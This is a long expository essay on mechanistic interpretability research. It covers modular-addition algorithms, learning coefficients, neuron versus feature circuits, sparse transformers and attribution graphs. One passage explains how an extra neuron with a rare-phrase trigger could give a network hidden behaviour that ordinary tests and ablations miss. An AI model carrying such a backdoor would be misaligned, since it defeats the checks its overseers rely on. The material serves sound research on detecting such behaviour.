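The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 0 and 1 and 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is never negative, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero, which happens when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint can't be used to tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart. Using several circles helps because different pairs are opposite on each one.

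Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first, distance irrelevance, is low if the score of the right answer depends mainly on the difference between the two numbers, as it does in Pizza. It was 0.17 in a network with attention fixed to be uniform and 0.85 in one with ordinary attention. The second, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the vectors for the first and second numbers. The responses are identical if the network uses only the sum of the two vectors. Gradient symmetricity was 99% in the network with uniform attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

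The first of these measurements uses only inputs and outputs. The two networks give the same answers, but they compute different functions if we count the scores as part of the output, so part of the difference between the algorithms is visible in function space. The scores are only evidence of which algorithm a network runs, though, because one could build a network that runs Clock and then multiplies the scores by Pizza's extra factor.

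### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us recover a number in a known range from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and a few frequencies together identify one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

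Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that trained networks use Clock at all. For every pair of numbers, they plotted the combined inputs of all the MLP neurons that share a frequency. The plot should show a circle if the network uses Clock and a filled disc if it uses Pizza. They found the same disc in both kinds of network, including a supposed Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

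They also compared where neurons respond most strongly in 703 trained networks. By their measure, networks with ordinary attention were at least five times closer to those with uniform attention than to a third kind, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The third kind keeps the two angles separate, so its points form a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

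Some of the original contrast remains. The small differences between the two kinds of transformer were statistically significant, and gradient symmetricity still distinguished most, but not all, of the networks. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to a + b, as expected under Clock.

Researchers have not settled on one description of the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still says that the standard network runs the Clock algorithm. Researchers can check every possible input and read every weight in modular addition networks, so neither the function nor the implementation is in doubt. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the implementation's detail counts as part of the algorithm.

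Other examples don't depend on how one describes a trained network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* constructs two systems of four noisy units. In one, each unit reads the other three, while in the other, the units form a chain and each copies the one before it. With the right noise levels, each system's output after two steps equals its input 57.8% of the time, whatever state the other units start in. But the first system scores 0.28 bits and the second zero on a measure of how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts.

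The most familiar counterexample is a lookup table. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) notes that if matching inputs and outputs were enough, a table that lists every answer would perform the same computation as the system it copies. A table with 12,769 entries could replace the network of Nanda and colleagues for anyone who only needs the sums. But changing one entry in the table changes only one sum, while removing one frequency from the network affects the scores for nearly all of them.

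### Agreeing on every test

We can test a language model on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. If two models agree on a million randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about three in a million inputs of the same kind, which could still mean up to 3,000 disagreements in a billion uses. The tests don't measure whether the models agree on other kinds of input.

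It is easy to build two networks that pass the same tests but differ elsewhere. Suppose one computes f(x) and the other computes

f(x) + 100·ReLU(x − 1000)

The two networks agree for every x up to 1,000. In a language model, the trigger could be a rare phrase instead of a large number. We would notice the extra neuron if we read the weights of this small network, but ablating it during ordinary tests would change nothing, because its output is already zero. Circuit methods that rely on a sample of inputs can therefore miss the trigger too.

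Ordinary training can also produce such pairs of networks. Early in training, the network of Nanda and colleagues got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on. By about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of those right too. The early and late versions give the same answers on the training pairs, although the early one has memorised them and the late one has learned to add.

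Testing on a wider range of inputs might help tell explanations apart. In 2026, researchers tried this on a tiny XOR network like those of Méloux and colleagues. Every subcircuit in such a network can be listed, and several give the right answer on all four standard inputs. The researchers compared the subcircuits' exact outputs with the full network's, added noise to the inputs, and tried inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1).

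When the network was trained on noisy inputs, the two best subcircuits behaved so much like it that neither did clearly better on any of these tests. Without the training noise, the subcircuits differed more, but none was best on every test. One handled noise better, and another did better on distant inputs. Under noise, some gave the right answer more often than the full network did, which counts against them as explanations of that network. How well behaviour could separate the explanations therefore depended on how the network was trained. The subcircuits may be unusually alike in a network this small, but a test that can't single one out when all of them are known is unlikely to do so in a large model.

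### Counting the settings that work equally well

A third approach treats behaviour as a function of the weights and studies how the loss or the outputs respond when the weights change. Examples include the neural tangent kernel and loss-landscape decomposition. The most developed version is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. Its main idea is to measure how many nearby weight settings are almost as good as the trained one.

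Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above that of the trained network. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced to study individual trained networks. The multiplicity m is 1 in simple cases, and then the logarithm disappears.

Suppose a network has one weight w and the loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 10 but the second by only about 3. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing to λ. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, a network with d weights has λ = d/2, and λ is lower if the loss rises more slowly, or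 not at all, in some directions.

For example, the neuron a·ReLU(bx) from the first section has two weights, but for positive b its output depends only on their product. If that product is 1, then λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Rescaling the neuron doesn't change λ, because no smooth, reversible change of coordinates does. So λ avoids the main problem with counting altered weights. But λ isn't a property of the function alone. The networks wx and w²x both output zero when w = 0, yet with squared error, λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

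The coefficient can also reveal redundancy that single ablations miss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the example

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0, much as a backup head can hide the effect of removing the main one. Each weight has λ = 0 when the other stays fixed. The two together have λ = 1/2 and m = 2, because f differs from 1 by (1 − a)(1 − b).

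*Patterning* (2026) explains that λ also determines which of several equally accurate algorithms Bayesian learning favours. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every weight setting, with higher probabilities for those that fit the data better. With n training examples, a solution's probability is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), so with a million examples, a solution with λ = 10 is about 10¹² times as probable as one with λ = 12. In principle, this could explain why a network learns one way of adding and not another when both give perfect answers. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, so the theory's prediction for ordinary training needs testing.

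### Sampling and susceptibilities

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead start at the trained weights and take many small random steps, with one force pulling towards low loss and another pulling back to the start. The average rise in loss gives an estimate of λ. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

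where nβ is the strength of the first force and γ that of the second. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) samples with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With those settings, a direction with curvature 10 would contribute 0.25 and one with curvature 1 only about 0.05, instead of the 0.5 that both contribute to the true λ. The estimate therefore mostly counts steep directions.

Susceptibilities use the same kind of sampling to connect a model's components with its training data. Suppose a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the data. The susceptibility of an attention head estimates how the loss would respond, averaged over nearby settings of that head's weights. No retraining is necessary, because up to a constant factor it equals

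χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

where L is the overall loss, ℓ is the loss on that token, and Cov is their covariance over the sampled settings. It is negative if disturbing the head in ways that raise the overall loss raises the loss on that token even more.

This gives every token a list of numbers, one for each component. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) argues that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar lists. *Embryology of a Language Model* computed the lists with four chains of 100 samples each to follow a small language model through training. Earlier work had divided that training into five stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer and interrupted patterns. It then developed heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. The earlier work also detected a distinct fifth stage but, as is typical of the approach, did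 not determine what mainly changed in it.

According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied the learning coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers. But nobody had checked the measurements at that scale against a circuit found by other means.

### A comparison with a known circuit

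Ji and colleagues made such a comparison in November 2026, using Pythia-1B and a bracket-matching task. Given a string such as `( [ ] (`, the model has to predict the right closing bracket. They used ablations and other interventions to find a circuit containing 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers. As a check, they removed the directions in which the circuit seemed to store the list of open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed at about 60% when they removed the same number of random directions instead.

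Ji and colleagues also found that standard sampling settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The resulting samples no longer described the region where the model computes the same function, so the researchers restricted their own samples to settings that nearly preserve the predictions.

In the fully trained model, ranking the 144 components by estimated learning coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. On natural text with brackets, the correlation was only 0.16, although the researchers had not identified a circuit for that text.

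Across 154 versions of the model saved during training, how steeply the loss rises around a component's weights tended to change when the effect of ablating that component changed, with a correlation of 0.51. But replacing the component's own ablation effect with the median for all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model and is little evidence about the role of any one component.

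A count of the steep directions, which is closer to λ itself, was more specific to each component. Yet among the circuit's components, changes in this count had almost no correlation with changes in the ablation effect (0.09). Ji and colleagues attribute this to the components growing stronger along directions that were already steep. The learning coefficient λ counts constraints and doesn't measure how much a component contributes. For example, if a network outputs sθ and training has set θ to 1, λ is 1/2 for any positive s, but setting θ to zero changes the output by s, which can be arbitrarily large.

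### What can each view predict?

Knowing the function lets us predict a model's answers on inputs like the ones we have tested, whatever its architecture, but not how the network will behave if we change it. Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in the embeddings of their Pizza network. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. In the Clock network, accuracy did not depend on the difference. We could not have predicted this contrast from the answers of the intact networks, which were always right, although their scores gave some indication of it.

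An internal description can also reveal changes before they appear in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues removed every frequency except the five important ones and measured how well their network did. Its performance on this test improved steadily while the full network's accuracy on new pairs was still low, so the addition algorithm was already forming. However, they could define this measurement only because they had already worked out the finished algorithm. Someone watching a large model learn a new skill would not know which frequencies or parts to keep.

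The learning coefficient and susceptibilities don't require that knowledge. Researchers can compute them for every component throughout training, whereas finding circuits usually takes separate work for each task. These measures can indicate that something is changing and which components to examine, but as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, they don't identify the computation involved.

A defender of the function-space view could expand the definition of a function to include how the outputs respond to interventions inside the network, as causal abstraction does. Ji and colleagues define their response map this way, and it distinguishes networks that give the same outputs without intervention. The lookup table and the addition network would then count as different. But to list the interventions, we first have to choose which parts of the network to intervene on, and networks with different parts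 have no common list. The expanded function is more informative, but it loses the independence from implementation that made the original attractive.

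## Does the number of circuits depend on the units they are built from?

Researchers can choose different parts of the same network as the nodes of a circuit, and the choice can greatly change the circuit's size. Suppose one hidden neuron in an MLP layer has an activation of 2, all the others are at zero, and the neuron's outgoing weights are (1, −1, 3, 1). The layer then adds (2, −2, 6, 2) to the residual stream. A circuit needs one node to account for this output if its nodes are hidden neurons, but four if its nodes are the coordinates of the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, one neuron's output could require 4,096 coordinate nodes.

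Building a circuit from neurons can also take more nodes than building it from feature directions. Suppose two neurons represent one feature by the activations (1, 1) and another by (1, −1). A circuit that uses only one of these features needs both neurons, but it would need only one node if the nodes were the two feature directions. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives cases like this as one way for neurons to respond to several things without superposition, because there are only as many features as neurons but each feature is spread across both neurons.

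### Learned features

Researchers usually don't know which directions a model uses, so they train a second network to find some. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one of the model's activation vectors, x, and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W_dec f + b₁

The list f has one entry for each learned feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Its units approximate the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder's units only describe the activations at one place in the network.

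Researchers choose the number of features. One published set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features for every 4,096 coordinates. In a larger autoencoder, a feature for dogs might split into features for several breeds, which researchers call feature splitting. A general feature can also lose some of its cases to a narrower one, which they call absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might stay off at "snake" because a separate snake feature already carries that information.

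*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points. One can then ask how well the inputs that activate a feature match those a person would group together. The paper distinguishes three degrees of match, from merely detecting a concept to approximating it, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether an autoencoder has a dog feature.

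Autoencoders also miss part of the activations. The missing part, x − x̂, can affect the model's answer, so circuit studies often add it as an "error" node, which nobody can interpret. Méloux and colleagues warn that some methods, including autoencoders, can make even a network with random weights look interpretable.

### Equally small circuits made of neurons

Many researchers accepted these drawbacks because they believed circuits made of neurons would be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can do about as well as learned features with two changes to the usual method.

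They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, they estimated how much each node contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits. They kept the nodes with the highest estimates, replaced the others with their average activations, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 when every node is at its average, and 4.6 when only the circuit is running, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also applied this formula after ablating the circuit instead of the other nodes, in which case a perfect circuit would score 0.

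The first change was to build circuits from the hidden neurons of each MLP layer, which form a privileged basis. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the layer's output, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which fits the example of one neuron and four coordinates.

The second change was a better way to estimate each node's contribution. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between a node's activations on the two sentences. This takes several passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats attention patterns, normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants for a given input. The rest of the calculation is almost linear, so a single pass is enough. The one nonlinear step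 left is a multiplication inside each MLP layer. RelP halves the gradient there, because multiplying the input by the full gradient would count the product twice. For example, if two quantities both equal 3x, their product at x = 1 is 9, but x times the gradient is 18.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits built from hidden neurons were also much smaller than those built from output coordinates in two Gemma 2 models. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model, so the approximations affected only the choice of neurons.

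The size of the circuit in this study depends on whether one counts nodes or edges. Arora and colleagues report about 200 nodes, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes. When they also selected edges, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they kept about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness above 80%.

They also traced how a chat-trained version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, they could change the answer from the capital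 to the state by adjusting a single neuron.

One could therefore describe this circuit as having 6, 23 or 257 parts. The interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their labels suggest, but they don't show that the other 234 are unimportant. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Does each neuron have one job?

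A circuit of 200 neurons is easier to understand if each neuron does one recognisable thing. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons do. Neurons in current language models can have strong positive or negative activations, so Cammarata considers these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

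In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for what counts as one job have all changed since then. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these responses as offshoots of one job, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on that choice and on the minimum activation strength included.

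Cammarata calls the process that produces such offshoots recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the network had packed unrelated things together to save space. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the image network InceptionV1 in this way, including the car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons. He and Olah found that example together, but he now considers their interpretation a mistake because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination.

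Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't the main problem in InceptionV1, though language models have far more to represent than an image classifier. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. The number of neurons for a concept therefore depends on the network's width, much as the number of learned features depends on the size of the autoencoder.

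In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small MLPs, or experts, in a layer. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations, the loss rose by 2.9%. Small increases in loss can matter. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 0.4% was equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training, although the two models are too different for an exact comparison.

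Tigges and colleagues also traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested how well the descriptions worked. A model that had read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description could leave out a rare second mode and still score well. The descriptions also did well on harder tests. Activations simulated from them repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly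 than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

### Counting what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The lens uses Jacobians averaged over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

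One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". The neuron has two unrelated functions if we count the subjects that activate it, but one if we count what it adds. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

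This result is consistent with the older finding that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector, so counting its jobs by its outputs will tend to give fewer than counting them by its inputs. The lens also relies on an average, and later layers could use a neuron's output differently in a particular context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions contribute noisy gradients that distort the average, and they developed an improved lens to reduce this distortion.

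Shone and Dunlap also considered the objection that models spread facts over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still see how the model recalls it. This answers the objection for someone who wants to understand the model, but deleting the fact still requires changing many neurons, which other facts may also depend on.

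In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. The comparison of fine-tuned models with their original versions suggests that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits the earlier evidence that it mostly builds on existing mechanisms.

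### A smaller share of a larger number

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) objected that Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in only one model and had left out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

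The objection also covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each one, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons it must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the four families without experts, the share falls as models grow, but the number rises:

| Family | Weights | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
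| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that are active falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so a researcher has 20 times as many active neurons to explain in the larger model. This is consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement, because that circuit only had to reproduce the difference between two logits.

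Expert neurons may seem to have one job partly because the router sends them only one kind of token. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective on those groups. This check has not yet covered the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on token identity.

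testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that descriptions of neurons matter most for inputs that nobody has examined. The essay suggests testing them on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron with one job on ordinary text might turn out to have another on these.

Another objection comes from AlexNet, an older image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons are less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. If Cammarata is right about architecture, this result may not apply to newer networks, but it does show that neurons aren't a good choice in every network.

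### Training a model to have few connections

One can also train a model whose neurons have few connections, instead of looking for better units in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

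They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Each node in their graph is a neuron, an attention channel (one coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector), or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning method learns which nodes to keep, much as Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. It replaces the activations of the other nodes with their averages on ordinary code. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15 on the task, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

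The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Some of this difference follows from the definition of an edge. Ten neurons that each read the same ten coordinates have 100 edges, but if each neuron reads only two of those coordinates, there are 20 edges between the same number of nodes. Even so, having fewer edges to trace makes the computation easier to follow.

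The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

The best evidence for the bracket-counting circuit comes from a prediction about the whole model. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text to decide how many brackets it must close. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists. It did, even without any pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the sparse model fail by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

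Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, mainly because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights poorly. Making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also did other things.

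A sparse model is also a different network from the dense one that people want to understand. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), proposes two ways forward, which are to extract sparse circuits from dense models and to find more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

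### Readable but unfaithful

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the pruning method was partly constructing circuits that the full models didn't use.

In one test, the method had to find a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, where the text calls for "he" or "she". With about 30 nodes, the pruned model gave these nonsensical answers more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsensical task needed a larger circuit, though not a very large one.

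Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". During the search for a circuit, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by using the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The second strategy is a shortcut that fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of such sentences right. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target on the original sentences, but many of these circuits relied on the shortcut and failed almost completely on the same-gender ones.

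The circuits also differed internally from the full model. In the pronoun task, one attention head focused on the name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the pruned model. This still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names. In other circuits, some nodes represented different information after pruning than before.

A few nodes can also seem sufficient because of normalisation. Removing most of a model shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step scales up whatever is left. A few nodes can then influence the answer as strongly as hundreds did before. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

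The replication mostly set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes instead of 10. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse models. Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits don't pass a stricter test that replaces the supposedly irrelevant nodes with any values they take on ordinary text. Their prediction about long lists is better evidence than the pruning scores because it concerns the unpruned model.

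*Sparse Transformer*, which used a different search, tested 16 circuits of 20 neurons each. When run alone, 14 of them kept at least 95% of the target token's normal probability. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less of its normal value in only 11 of the 16 cases. For some tokens, then, a small circuit reproduced the prediction but removing it left much of the probability intact, probably because other routes through the model support the same token.

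Each of these circuits explains a model on one narrow task, but the parts of a circuit may also do other things outside that task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* instead tries to explain single weights across the full range of training text. A language model writes a short description of when a weight matters, and the method tests that description on new text. The method explained 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5 to 9% in two dense ones. Sparse training therefore helps considerably, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained.

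### What a count of circuits means

The number of nodes in a circuit doesn't include the parameters needed to define those nodes. An autoencoder with 32,768 features for 4,096 coordinates has about 268 million weights, and an explanation that uses 100 of its features still depends on all the directions it learned. Neurons need no learned dictionary and leave no error node, so they are the natural first choice when they give circuits of similar size.

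But the number of neurons isn't a property of the function either, since duplicating neurons can double it without changing the output. Counting parameter components would give yet another number. Grouping the nodes makes the explanation easier to follow, but someone has to decide which differences between the nodes matter.

Researchers can still use a count to compare models if they keep everything else the same, as Gao and colleagues did when they used one definition of an edge and one target loss for both sparse and dense models. Saying that a behaviour has one circuit, or that its circuit has 200 parts, tells us little about the model unless we also know how the parts were defined and what loss the circuit had to reach. Researchers can instead compare explanations in different units by testing their predictions. For example, an explanation based on neurons, learned features or single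 weights might predict that a model will fail on a longer list, which researchers can test on the whole model.

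## What can circuit analysis establish about a large language model?

Researchers have mostly traced circuits in small models, or for one narrow task at a time. In March 2025, Anthropic published an attempt to trace them in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study how Haiku does arithmetic, writes rhymes and answers questions. The method produces an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly the parts of a model influenced one another while the model processed one prompt.

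### How to build an attribution graph

The first step is to replace the model's MLP layers with features that are easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a kind of transcoder in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. It approximates the output of the MLP in layer ℓ as

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k up to ℓ

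where a_k lists the activations of the features in layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} holds the vectors they write to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on a typical token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Errors of this size add up. When the team ran an 18-layer model with features in place of its MLPs, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (They used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

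The second step therefore makes the replacement exact for one prompt. The researchers fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values in the original model. At each layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the features' approximation. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, only on that prompt, because the error terms are different for every input. The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make even random features match.

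The third step is to calculate the edges. With attention and normalisation fixed, the total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of node s to node t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the combined weight of all the direct paths from s to t. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 1.5. If the other edges into the "Texas" feature add up to −0.2, its total input is 1.3. Error terms are nodes too, but nothing leads into them, so one can't trace their influence any further back.

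Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The method estimates each node's total influence on the output along all paths and removes the least influential nodes and edges. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. On one prompt, the completeness score (explained below) was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27. The researchers then group related nodes by hand into "supernodes", such as all the features related to Texas.

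### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with a group of features labelled "say a capital" to promote "say Austin". Other connections run directly from Dallas to Austin.

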